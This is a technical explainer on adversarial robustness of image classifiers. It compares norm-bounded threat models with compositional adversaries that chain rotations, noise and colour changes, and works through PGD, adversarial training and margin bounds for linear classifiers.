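# Compositional adversaries in machine learning, and how they differ from norm-bounded attacks

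## What does a norm-bounded attack model allow?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Much of the work concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, here an image stored as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker who can edit a picture of a cat before it reaches the classifier can often change the label while the picture still plainly shows a cat. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, uses the term "adversarial example" for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model make a mistake, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

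Most research assumes a norm-bounded adversary, which can only add faint noise to an image's pixels. A norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers, limits the amount of noise. A compositional adversary can make several kinds of changes to the same image, such as a small rotation followed by noise. How much the extra changes help the attacker depends on what noise alone can do.

A threat model defines what the attacker knows and may do. Most of the literature assumes a white-box attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) uses a typical version, in which the attacker knows the architecture, parameters, defence, loss function and its gradients, but cannot change the training data or the trained parameters. The defender therefore moves first. Goodfellow points out that the opposite order is much less interesting, because a defender who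 has already seen the attacks can train on them and usually wins.

A(x) is the set of all images the attacker could submit in place of x. If y is the correct label, the attacker succeeds when A(x) contains some x′ with f(x′) ≠ y.

### The three usual norms

Write δ for the change to the image, one number per pixel value. The $L_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes, the $L_2$ norm is the ordinary straight-line length, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest single change:

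$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

A norm-bounded adversary with budget ε may add any δ whose norm is at most ε, as long as the pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The resulting A(x) is a "ball" around x, though only the $L_2$ ball is round. For an image of three grey pixels the $L_\infty$ ball is a cube and the $L_1$ ball an octahedron. Here are three possible changes to such an image:

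| Change δ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.06 | 0.035 | 0.02 |
| (0.03, −0.01, 0.02) | 0.06 | 0.037 | 0.03 |
| (0.06, 0, 0) | 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.06 |

An $L_1$ budget of 0.06 allows all three. The most common $L_\infty$ budget, 8/255 or about 0.031, allows the first two but not the third. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) studies this difference on real images, where attacks of equal $L_1$ size can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many.

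The two balls differ more as the number of pixels grows. In CIFAR-10, the benchmark for most results in this field, each image is 32 by 32 pixels in colour, or 3,072 values. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 stays inside the $L_\infty$ ball, but the change has an $L_2$ length of 1.74. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) uses the usual $L_2$ budget of 128/255, about 0.5. That budget lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, sixteen times the $L_\infty$ limit. Neither ball contains the other, so a model that resists one attacker may not resist the other.

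### Measuring the worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst change in A(x):

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x'\in A(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

Because the score takes the minimum over the ball, a single misclassified point makes the whole input count as a failure, however many other points the model gets right. Researchers can't test every point in a 3,072-dimensional cube, so in practice they run an attack and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 images right and an attack makes it misclassify 33 of those. The reported robust accuracy is 52 percent, but the true figure may be lower, because a stronger attack might find more failures.

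The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It grew out of the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which moves every pixel once, by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the model's loss. PGD takes many smaller steps and returns to the ball after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

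$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{A(x)}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

where L is the loss, θ stands for the model's parameters, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside A(x) by the nearest point inside. Take the three-pixel image (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), a budget of 0.03 and steps of 0.02, and suppose that the loss rises when the first and third pixels get brighter and the second gets darker. The first step gives (0.52, 0.18, 0.92). The second gives (0.54, 0.16, 0.94), which is too far, so the projection clips it to (0.53, 0.17, 0.93).

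Gradient ascent on a neural network's loss could easily stall on a poor local maximum. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

That was too optimistic, at least for PGD as people ran it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces two failures to the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. The failure caused by the loss is easy to reproduce. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged, but pushes the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the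 model appears robust. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to show that one published defence was less robust than it had appeared.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence. The first two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

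### Training against the ball

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which a few steps of PGD solve approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images instead of the clean ones. In 2017, this method produced a CIFAR-10 network with 46 percent accuracy against the strongest attacks tested.

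Training a model to resist these attacks also lowers its accuracy on clean images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) explains why with a toy example. Inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the label alternates between two classes every ε. The best ordinary classifier makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but an attacker who can move a point by ε can always push it into the next stretch, so the classifier's robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer is less accurate on clean inputs but more robust, scoring 50 percent with or without an attack.

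The general version splits robust error into natural error (clean inputs that the model gets wrong) and boundary error (inputs it gets right but which lie within ε of its decision boundary). Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each. In the notation of Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, the objective is

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'\in A(x)}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

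where f(x) now stands for the model's full output, not only its top label. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the output on the clean image and the output on its worst perturbed copy, and the true label does not appear in it. A larger β buys robustness at the expense of clean accuracy. Neither objective requires A(x) to be a norm ball: a defender can put in any set for which some attack can search, which is how later work adapts both to richer adversaries.

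### Why the norm ball became standard

Goodfellow, who helped establish the convention, describes the norm-bounded model as a "toy game" with a practical purpose. Scoring a classifier on an image requires the correct label. People can label a fixed test set, but paying them to label every image an attack produces is slow and expensive. If the attacker can make only small changes to a labeled image, the original label still applies. On this account, the bound ε should be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows, even if a person can notice the noise.

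The same reasoning favours $L_\infty$. Goodfellow compared different digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals, leaving out the 1s. The closest pair in $L_2$, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, added to another 4, had an $L_2$ norm of 4.8, yet the image was still a 4. An $L_2$ budget big enough for the noise would therefore also let an attacker turn one digit into another. In $L_\infty$, the noise measures at most 0.3 and different digits are at least 0.76 apart, so a budget can allow the noise without allowing that change.

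The norm ball also became standard because it is convenient. A single number sets the attack budget. Projection onto the $L_\infty$ ball is clipping, and projection onto the $L_2$ ball is rescaling, so PGD takes little more compute than ordinary gradient steps. Two groups that both report robust accuracy at 8/255 can also compare their results directly. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count this comparability among the ball's merits.

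The convention still holds in 2026. Jung and Szyller describe the norm-bounded white-box threat model as "established" and test at 8/255 to match standard practice. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), which studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, calls $L_\infty$-bounded PGD "the field-standard threat model". *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests a new defence with AutoAttack at 8/255. Some recent critics want changes, but mostly ones that still use norm bounds. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to scoring models at a single ε, and show that on CIFAR-10 changing the $L_2$ budget moves 17 defences by at least five places in the ranking. They propose replacing the single score with a curve over many budgets, for four norms.

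Researchers may keep studying norm-bounded attacks partly because even this simplified problem is still hard. Sournac and colleagues retrained the classic methods under one protocol. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 85.1 percent clean accuracy and 51.6 percent robust accuracy, while TRADES reached 84.5 and 52.9 percent. Among the robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026), robust accuracy at a perturbation bound of 8/255 ranges from 27 to 64 percent. Rando and colleagues consider the problem largely unsolved.

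### What the ball leaves out

Consider a photograph that somebody brightens slightly, adding 0.2 to every pixel value. Nobody would relabel it. Its $L_\infty$ distance from the original is 0.2, or 51/255, more than six times the usual budget. On a CIFAR-10 image the $L_2$ distance is about 11, against a budget of 0.5. (Both figures ignore pixels that are already too bright to gain the full 0.2.)

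Shifting the picture by one pixel can cause an even larger change in pixel values. Where a black pixel sits next to a white one, the shift turns black into white, a change of 255/255. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the one-pixel shift as its example of a change that people barely notice but that is large in every $L_p$ norm for most images.

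Rowe and colleagues scaled, rotated and translated a copy of every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, then measured the $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances between each copy and its original. No copy fell inside the usual norm balls. This result applies to transformations of the size they used, since a rotation by a tiny fraction of a degree would change the pixels so little that the copy would stay inside. Their copies look much like the originals and plainly show the same objects, but a guarantee for the norm ball covers none of them.

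Raising ε until the ball includes such copies does not work, because brightness shifts and rotations have only one or a few parameters each, and a ball large enough to contain them also contains a vast number of other changes. At ε = 51/255, the ball would contain the brightened photograph along with every other pattern of changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, including patterns that an attacker has tuned to the model pixel by pixel. At ε = 0.5, it would contain a uniform grey square, whatever the original picture was. The model can give that square only one label, so no classifier could have a robust accuracy above 10 percent on a test set with ten equally sized classes.

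Rando and colleagues describe robustness in the ball as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, which seems the fairest reading. Gilmer and colleagues are harsher. They searched for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable from the original, and could not find a compelling case. Their best example of a real attacker is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright filter. Viewers will tolerate a worse picture to see the fight, so the pirate can crop it, add a border or film a television screen. Some of their criticism would apply to any threat model of the form A(x), including compositional ones, because some attacks have no starting image to perturb. For example, a person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

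For attackers who start from a given image, restricting the attack to one kind of change has little justification beyond convenience. Talluri (2026) complains in *Auto-ART* that evaluations rely on single norms while real adversaries combine spatial, semantic and compression changes, but gives no measurements of real attackers. Rowe and colleagues use the example of a photograph that is rotated slightly and then given noise within the usual 8/255 bound. The rotation doesn't change the label, and the noisy version looks the same to a person as the rotated one. An attacker who can make both changes has no reason to make only one, and the pirate who points a camera at a television changes the angle, colours and noise all at once.

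## What can a compositional adversary do?

A compositional adversary makes one change to an image and then makes another change to the result. Suppose $A_1(x)$ contains every image that the attacker can reach from x by a bounded rotation, and $A_2(x)$ every image reachable by bounded noise. Rotating x gives some x′ in $A_1(x)$, and adding noise to x′ gives some image in $A_2(x')$. The attacker may pick any x′, so the full set of possible results is

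$$(A_2\circ A_1)(x)=\bigcup_{x'\in A_1(x)}A_2(x')$$

The circle notation is read from right to left, so the attacker applies $A_1$ first. With three or more perturbation types, the attacker applies each one to the output of the one before, using the full budget for that type. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this chaining by defining a threat model as a function from sets of images to sets of images, so that the output of one threat model can be the input of the next.

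Rowe and colleagues study noise on top of rotation and translation, or RT for short, where a translation is a horizontal or vertical shift. Write T(x; θ, u, v) for the image x after a rotation by θ degrees and a shift of u pixels across and v pixels down. Their composed set is an $L_\infty$ ball around every allowed copy of the image:

$$A_{L_\infty\circ RT}(x)=\bigcup_{|\theta|\le 30^\circ,\;|u|,|v|\le 3}\{z:\|z-T(x;\theta,u,v)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

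The experiments limit rotations to 30 degrees and shifts to 3 pixels, with ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10. Trying every angle is impossible, so the search uses a grid of 12 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which produces 300 copies of each image. Even on this coarse grid, the adversary has 300 balls to search, compared with one for a norm-bounded adversary.

### Weaker ways to use two perturbation types

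Much of the work on multiple perturbation types assumes a union adversary, which applies only one type to each image, whichever works best. Its set is $A_1(x)\cup A_2(x)$. On the grid above, this set consists of one ball of noise around the original plus 300 rotated and shifted copies without noise. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prefer this worst case to an average over attack types because it is closer to what matters for security.

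Researchers still report union scores. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) covers 12 attack types, including noise, spatial distortion and recolouring. One network trained on $L_\infty$ noise averaged 61.7 percent accuracy across the 12, but 13.2 percent against their union, because different attacks caused errors on different images.

Tramèr and Boneh also introduced the affine adversary, which combines two attack types, using a share β of the first type's budget and 1 − β of the second's, for any β it chooses. Their CIFAR-10 budgets were 4/255 for noise, 30 degrees for rotation and 3 pixels for shifts. An even split therefore allows noise of up to 2/255, together with a rotation of up to 15 degrees and a shift of up to 1.5 pixels. They trained a network on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each image. It classified 65.7 percent of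 test images correctly against the union adversary and 56.0 percent against the affine one.

### Why composition is at least as strong

If every perturbation type includes "no change", such as zero noise or a rotation of zero degrees, the compositional adversary can reach every image z that the union adversary can. If z is in $A_1(x)$, the attacker can rotate x into z and then add zero noise. If z is in $A_2(x)$, the attacker can rotate x by zero degrees and then reach z by adding noise.

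The affine adversary sits in between. Setting β to 0 or 1 gives it one type at full budget, so it covers the union, and no split gives it more of either type than the compositional adversary already has. Robust accuracy takes the worst case over a set, and enlarging the set can't improve the worst case. Writing RA for robust accuracy,

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{composed}}\le \mathrm{RA}_{\text{affine}}\le \mathrm{RA}_{\text{union}}\le \min(\mathrm{RA}_1,\mathrm{RA}_2)$$

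The argument depends on the "no change" condition, because an attacker who had to rotate every image by at least 10 degrees could not submit one with only noise added.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network that had 92.6 percent accuracy on clean images. Shifts alone lowered this to 66.2 percent, rotations alone to 24.7 percent, and both together to 2.8 percent. By the inequalities above, an attacker who could either shift or rotate each image, but not both, would leave the accuracy between 2.8 and 24.7 percent.

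Measured accuracies can violate the inequalities, because an attack finds only some of the failures. Jordan and colleagues tested a network trained with the fast gradient sign method. Its accuracy was 0.49 percent under PGD noise and 0.69 percent under noise combined with rotation and translation. The combined attack could have matched the noise attack by not moving the image, so its search must have missed some failures. The gap is tiny here, but the same reasoning applies whenever a composed attack appears weaker than one of its parts.

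### Robustness to the union is not enough

A model can resist the union adversary and still fail against a compositional one. Suppose an image has two grey pixels, 0.8 on the left and 0.4 on the right. The attacker has two types of perturbation. Noise changes each pixel by up to 0.03, and scaling multiplies both pixels by the same factor between 0.9 and 1.1. The classifier gives the correct label as long as the left pixel exceeds the right one by less than 0.48.

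| Adversary | Best attack | Resulting pixels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | +0.03 left, −0.03 right | (0.83, 0.37) | 0.46 |
| Scaling only | times 1.1 | (0.88, 0.44) | 0.44 |
| Union | noise | (0.83, 0.37) | 0.46 |
| Affine | whole budget on noise | (0.83, 0.37) | 0.46 |
| Compositional | times 1.1, then noise | (0.91, 0.41) | 0.50 |

Only the compositional adversary gets past 0.48. The affine adversary gains nothing from mixing noise and scaling, because the noise budget is worth 0.06 and the scaling budget only 0.04, so moving any share from noise to scaling loses more than it gains.

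The example is a special case of a theorem in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019). The theorem covers greyscale images of at least two pixels, with a scaling budget $\varepsilon_2$ and a smaller noise budget $\varepsilon_1$. If at least one pixel is brighter than $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_2$ (0.3 in the example), scaling followed by noise reaches images that neither change can reach alone.

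Jordan and colleagues prove a similar result for noise combined with flow, a perturbation that slides each pixel by its own small distance. Flow changes almost nothing inside a flat patch of sky, so only noise can alter the patch much. At a sharp edge, flow can change a pixel by far more than the noise limit, because the pixel takes on part of its neighbour's value. An image with both a flat patch and a sharp edge therefore has altered versions that neither noise nor flow could produce alone. With noise of up to 8 steps out of 255 and slides of up to half a pixel, this is true of any image where one pixel differs from all its neighbours by less than 8 steps and another differs from a directly adjacent pixel by more than 16, as is the case in almost any photograph.

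These theorems show only that the composed set is larger. A given model may or may not make mistakes on the extra images.

### When composition adds nothing new

Composing two perturbations of the same type usually gives a bigger budget for that type. Suppose an attacker adds $L_\infty$ noise of up to $\varepsilon_1$ and then more noise of up to $\varepsilon_2$. The total change to any pixel is at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$. In the other direction, any change δ within $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ splits into two steps that respect the separate budgets:

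$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}\,\delta+\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}\,\delta$$

So noise of 8/255 followed by noise of 4/255 reaches exactly the ball of radius 12/255. This attacker is stronger than one using either step alone, but is still an ordinary norm-bounded adversary. The same proof works for any norm, provided both steps use the same one. An affine adversary doesn't reach the larger ball, because its budget of 8β + 4(1 − β), in units of 1/255, never exceeds 8. Mixing different norms, such as $L_1$ and $L_\infty$, produces a set shaped like neither norm's ball.

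### Order

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) defines a brightness change as adding a constant to every pixel and a contrast change as multiplying every pixel by a constant. After each step, it clips the values to the range from 0 to 1. The result can depend on the order of the steps. With a brightness change of 0.2 and a contrast factor of 0.7, a pixel of 0.8 becomes 1.0 and then 0.70 if brightness is changed first, but 0.56 and then 0.76 if contrast is changed first.

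The order can also determine whether clipping destroys information. If the attacker brightens first, a neighbouring pixel of 0.9 also ends up at 0.70, because clipping sets both pixels to white before the scaling. If the attacker scales first, the two pixels stay distinct, at 0.76 and 0.83.

An attacker who controls both amounts can compensate for a bad order by brightening more, but only within the budget. Suppose the brightness change b can be anything from −0.2 to 0.2 and the contrast factor c anything from 0.7 to 1.3. Ignoring clipping, brightening first turns a pixel x into cx + cb, and scaling first turns it into cx + b. Both orders multiply the gap between two different grey levels by c, so in any image with at least two grey levels, the attacker can't get the same result with a different factor. At c = 0.7, brightening first can lift the image by at most 0.14, while scaling first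 can lift it by 0.2. At c = 1.3, the limits are 0.26 and 0.2, so each order can produce some results that the other can't.

Hsiung and colleagues therefore let the attacker choose the order as well. The reachable set becomes the union of the composed sets over all orders. With their six perturbation types, the attacker must search among 720 orders. *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) describes their browser demonstration, which lets visitors rearrange the steps and see how the image and the model's prediction change.

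With rotation and $L_\infty$ noise, rotating first is always at least as good for the attacker. The reason lies in how software rotates an image. The rotated pixel grid rarely lines up with the old one, so the program has to work out new values. Bilinear interpolation sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the four old pixels around the point it came from. If that point lies a fraction h of the way across and v of the way down between them, the new value is

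$$(1-h)(1-v)\,x_{00}+h(1-v)\,x_{10}+(1-h)v\,x_{01}+hv\,x_{11}$$

The four weights are never negative, and they add up to 1. (Where the point falls outside the picture, Engstrom and colleagues fill in black, which amounts to weights that add up to less than 1.) The weights depend on the angle and the shift but not on the pixel values. For a fixed rotation and shift, T is therefore linear, which means that T(x + δ) = T(x) + T(δ). Write $w_{ij}$ for the weight of old pixel j in new pixel i. If no entry of δ is larger than ε, then

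$$|T(\delta)_i|=\Big|\sum_j w_{ij}\,\delta_j\Big|\le\sum_j w_{ij}\,|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon$$

So adding noise δ and then rotating gives the same image as rotating and then adding noise T(δ), which is within the budget. Rotating first can therefore produce every image that the reverse order can.

For a given rotation or shift, adding the noise afterwards usually lets the attacker produce more images than adding it first, because averaging pixels removes fine noise. For example, a horizontal shift by half a pixel replaces each pixel with the average of two neighbours. Noise that alternates between +ε and −ε along each row cancels completely if it is added before this shift, but keeps its full strength if it is added after. The difference may be small in practice. Jordan and colleagues, who added the noise first, report that the order had no significant effect on how well their attacks worked.

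The proof depends on the interpolation method, the norm and the other perturbation. Bicubic interpolation, another common method, uses some negative weights, so it can amplify noise. In $L_2$, an enlargement that copies one noisy pixel to several places increases the norm of the noise. When the other perturbation is contrast, noise can do more damage if it is applied first, because a contrast factor of 1.3 turns noise of 8/255 into noise of 10.4/255.

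### Should every type keep its full budget?

Rowe and colleagues object that the affine adversary limits the attacker for no good reason. Faint noise is no easier to see on a rotated image, so rotating should not use up any of the noise budget. That seems right for noise and rotation, but it is less obvious for a long chain of visible changes, each of which might be acceptable alone. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) combine corruptions such as blur, brightness and pixelation, and warn that many combinations degrade the input so badly that a failure on it has little practical relevance.

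Jordan and colleagues measured how visible their combinations were with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them. Against a network trained on noise and flow together, noise of 8/255 left 36.1 percent accuracy at an average LPIPS distance of 2.83 (they multiply the scores by 1,000). Also allowing flow of up to 0.4 pixels lowered the accuracy to 22.8 percent and the distance to 2.63, so the combined attack was both stronger and harder to see. With full budgets of 8/255 and 1.6 pixels, accuracy fell to 9.7 percent at a distance of 4.13, compared with a distance of 5.00 for flow alone at 1.6 pixels. At least for these two types, and as far as LPIPS can measure, a full-budget combination is no more conspicuous than flow alone.

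### Where the idea and its names come from

The idea of a compositional adversary is a little older than the 2019 paper by Tramèr and Boneh, whom Rowe and colleagues credit with identifying the setting. In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues combined $L_\infty$ noise with rotations and translations, and found that the losses in accuracy roughly added up. Engstrom and colleagues also cite a private communication that year from Tramèr and Boneh about adding noise to a slightly rotated image with a few flipped pixels, so the two groups seem to have been thinking about the idea at the same time. Jordan and colleagues published the general formula in February 2019, two months before Tramèr and Boneh's paper, and Laidlaw and Feizi followed in June with a combination of noise and recolouring.

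Hsiung and colleagues combined hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and noise in one attack. They posted the work in early 2022 and published it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023. Some papers cite it as "Tsai et al." because the preprint listed Yun-Yun Tsai first. Later in 2022, Rowe and colleagues gave the set definition for noise and RT with full budgets.

"Composite", "compositional" and "combined" mostly mean the same thing, but "composite adversarial attack" is the name of two different methods. In the version by Hsiung and colleagues, the attacker composes perturbation types, each with its own budget. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, mainly compose attack algorithms. Their program might run the fast gradient sign method, then PGD, then a third algorithm, each starting from the previous one's output. Between steps it clips or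 rescales the total change to keep the result inside a single norm ball. It can also skip a step by using an "identity attack", which does nothing.

Chaining algorithms in this way leaves A(x) unchanged. It searches the same ball more thoroughly, much as AutoAttack does, so it can only bring the measured accuracy closer to the true robust accuracy for that ball. Composing perturbation types enlarges A(x) and can lower the true robust accuracy itself. A drop from 50 to 45 percent after chaining algorithms means that earlier attacks missed some failures, but the same drop after composing types may mean that the model faces a harder problem. Mao and colleagues also have an "unrestricted" version that does mix types, dropping the norm limit and drawing on spatial changes and 17 image corruptions.

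Recent work uses "compositional" even more loosely. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) composes learned models of natural variation, such as one for brightness and one for contrast, to train classifiers for conditions that occur together. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), several transformations can also affect separate objects in one image. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) lists composition and robustness to several norms separately among the ways to go beyond a norm ball.

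In what Arif and colleagues call "compositional robustness testing", several perturbations are also applied in a fixed order, each at a level from 0 (no change) to 5. Four perturbations give 1,296 possible settings. But they apply each setting to the whole test set and look for settings that greatly reduce accuracy, whereas a compositional adversary picks a setting for each image. Suppose one setting fools a model only on image A and another only on image B. If the test set contains just those two images, either setting alone leaves 50 percent accuracy, but an adversary who can switch between them leaves zero.

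## When do combined additive perturbations beat a choice of one?

Whether the extra images in a composed set help the attacker depends on the model. A linear classifier facing additive perturbations is the easiest case to work out. An additive perturbation adds a list of numbers δ to the pixel values, and the set of allowed lists is the same for every image. Noise bounded by any norm is additive, but rotation isn't, because the change it makes to a pixel depends on the rest of the picture.

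### The linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and returns the sign of the total, w·x + b. Its margin on an image with label y is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right. Noise δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). With a budget of ε, the attacker can lower the margin by at most ε times the dual norm of w:

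$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta$$

An $L_\infty$ attacker moves every pixel by the full ε, so every weight contributes and the dual norm is $\|w\|_1$. An $L_1$ attacker does best by putting all of ε into the pixel with the largest weight, so the dual norm is $\|w\|_\infty$. The $L_2$ norm is its own dual. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any convex loss that never rises as the margin grows, the worst-case loss is the loss at a margin of $m-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, which can be computed without PGD.

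Now give the attacker both kinds of noise, with budgets $\varepsilon_\infty$ and $\varepsilon_1$. The union adversary removes the larger of two amounts from the margin. The compositional adversary chooses each kind of noise separately and adds both, so it removes their sum (ignoring the limits on pixel values):

$$\text{union: }\max\big(\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1,\;\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty\big)\qquad\text{composition: }\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1+\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty$$

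Suppose an image with label +1 has four pixels with weights w = (3, 1, 1, 1), and the perturbation budgets are 0.1 in $L_\infty$ and 0.2 in $L_1$.

| Adversary | Best change to the pixels | Removed from the margin |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ noise only | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.6 |
| $L_1$ noise only | (−0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.6 |
| Union | either of the above | 0.6 |
| Affine, even split | (−0.15, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05) | 0.6 |
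| Compositional | (−0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 1.2 |

If an image has a margin of 0.9, the union adversary lowers it to 0.3 and the classifier still labels the image correctly, but the compositional adversary lowers it to −0.3 and the classifier gets it wrong.

So with full budgets, composition removes more margin than the better single type whenever w has any nonzero weight. It lowers accuracy further only if some test images have margins between the two amounts, which can be close together. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gives a weight of 1 to k of the 3,072 pixel values and ignores the rest, and the budgets are 8/255 for $L_\infty$ and 12 for $L_1$. The $L_\infty$ attacker removes 8k/255, while the $L_1$ attacker removes 12. If the classifier uses all 3,072 values, these amounts are 96.4 and 12, and composition adds about 12 percent to the better attack. At k = 40 they are 1.3 and 12, and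 composition adds about 10 percent. Composition doubles the margin removed only near k = 383, where the two attacks are equally strong. Training against the union may push a model towards that point, since it always trains against the stronger attack.

### Splitting the budget

The affine adversary gains nothing in the example above, or against any other linear classifier. If the $L_\infty$ attack removes $r_\infty$ from the margin and the $L_1$ attack removes $r_1$, a split that gives the $L_\infty$ attack a share β removes $\beta r_\infty+(1-\beta)r_1$. This is a weighted average of $r_\infty$ and $r_1$, so it can't exceed the larger one. Tramèr and Boneh state in their Claim 3 that, for any two $L_p$ norms and any data distribution, a linear classifier has the same robust accuracy against the affine adversary as against the union.

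We can also see this geometrically. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and the convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. The $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ balls are each convex, but their union is not, because the corners of the $L_1$ ball stick out through the faces of the $L_\infty$ ball, which is a cube. Every affine mix lies on a segment from a point in one ball to a point in the other, and together these segments fill exactly the convex hull of the union. A linear function on the hull always reaches its maximum somewhere in the union, so the new perturbations in the hull are no worse for a linear classifier than the worst one the union adversary already had.

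Composing two perturbation types, each at its full budget, is the same as splitting evenly between them with both budgets doubled. A linear classifier that resists the union at twice the budgets therefore also resists composition at the original budgets.

Tramèr and Boneh extend Claim 3 to models that are linear only within the two balls around each data point. This condition is slightly too weak for functions in general, because a mixed perturbation can lie outside both balls. For example, the even split in the table has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.15 and an $L_1$ size of 0.3, and each exceeds its budget. The model has to be linear across the whole convex hull of the two balls.

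In *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, Croce and Hein (2019) study ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network whose units pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of images into many flat-sided regions and acts as a linear classifier (plus constants) inside each. Because the regions are convex, one that contains both balls also contains their hull, so a network that classifies both balls correctly also classifies the hull correctly. In practice the regions may be much smaller than the balls, so Croce and Hein add a training term that pushes the region boundaries away from the training images.

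### Robustness to a third norm

The hull has a useful consequence for defenders. Suppose a linear classifier resists $L_1$ noise of 12 and $L_\infty$ noise of 8/255. How much $L_2$ noise must it then resist? Resisting the two attacks means that $\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1<m$ and $\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty<m$. An $L_2$ attacker needs noise of length $m/\|w\|_2$ to reach the decision boundary, and

$$\|w\|_2^2=\sum_i w_i^2\le\|w\|_\infty\|w\|_1<\frac{m^2}{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{m}{\|w\|_2}>\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}\approx 0.61$$

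Croce and Hein prove the exact version for every $L_p$ norm between the two. The largest $L_p$ ball inside the hull has radius

$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{(\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^q)^{1/q}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

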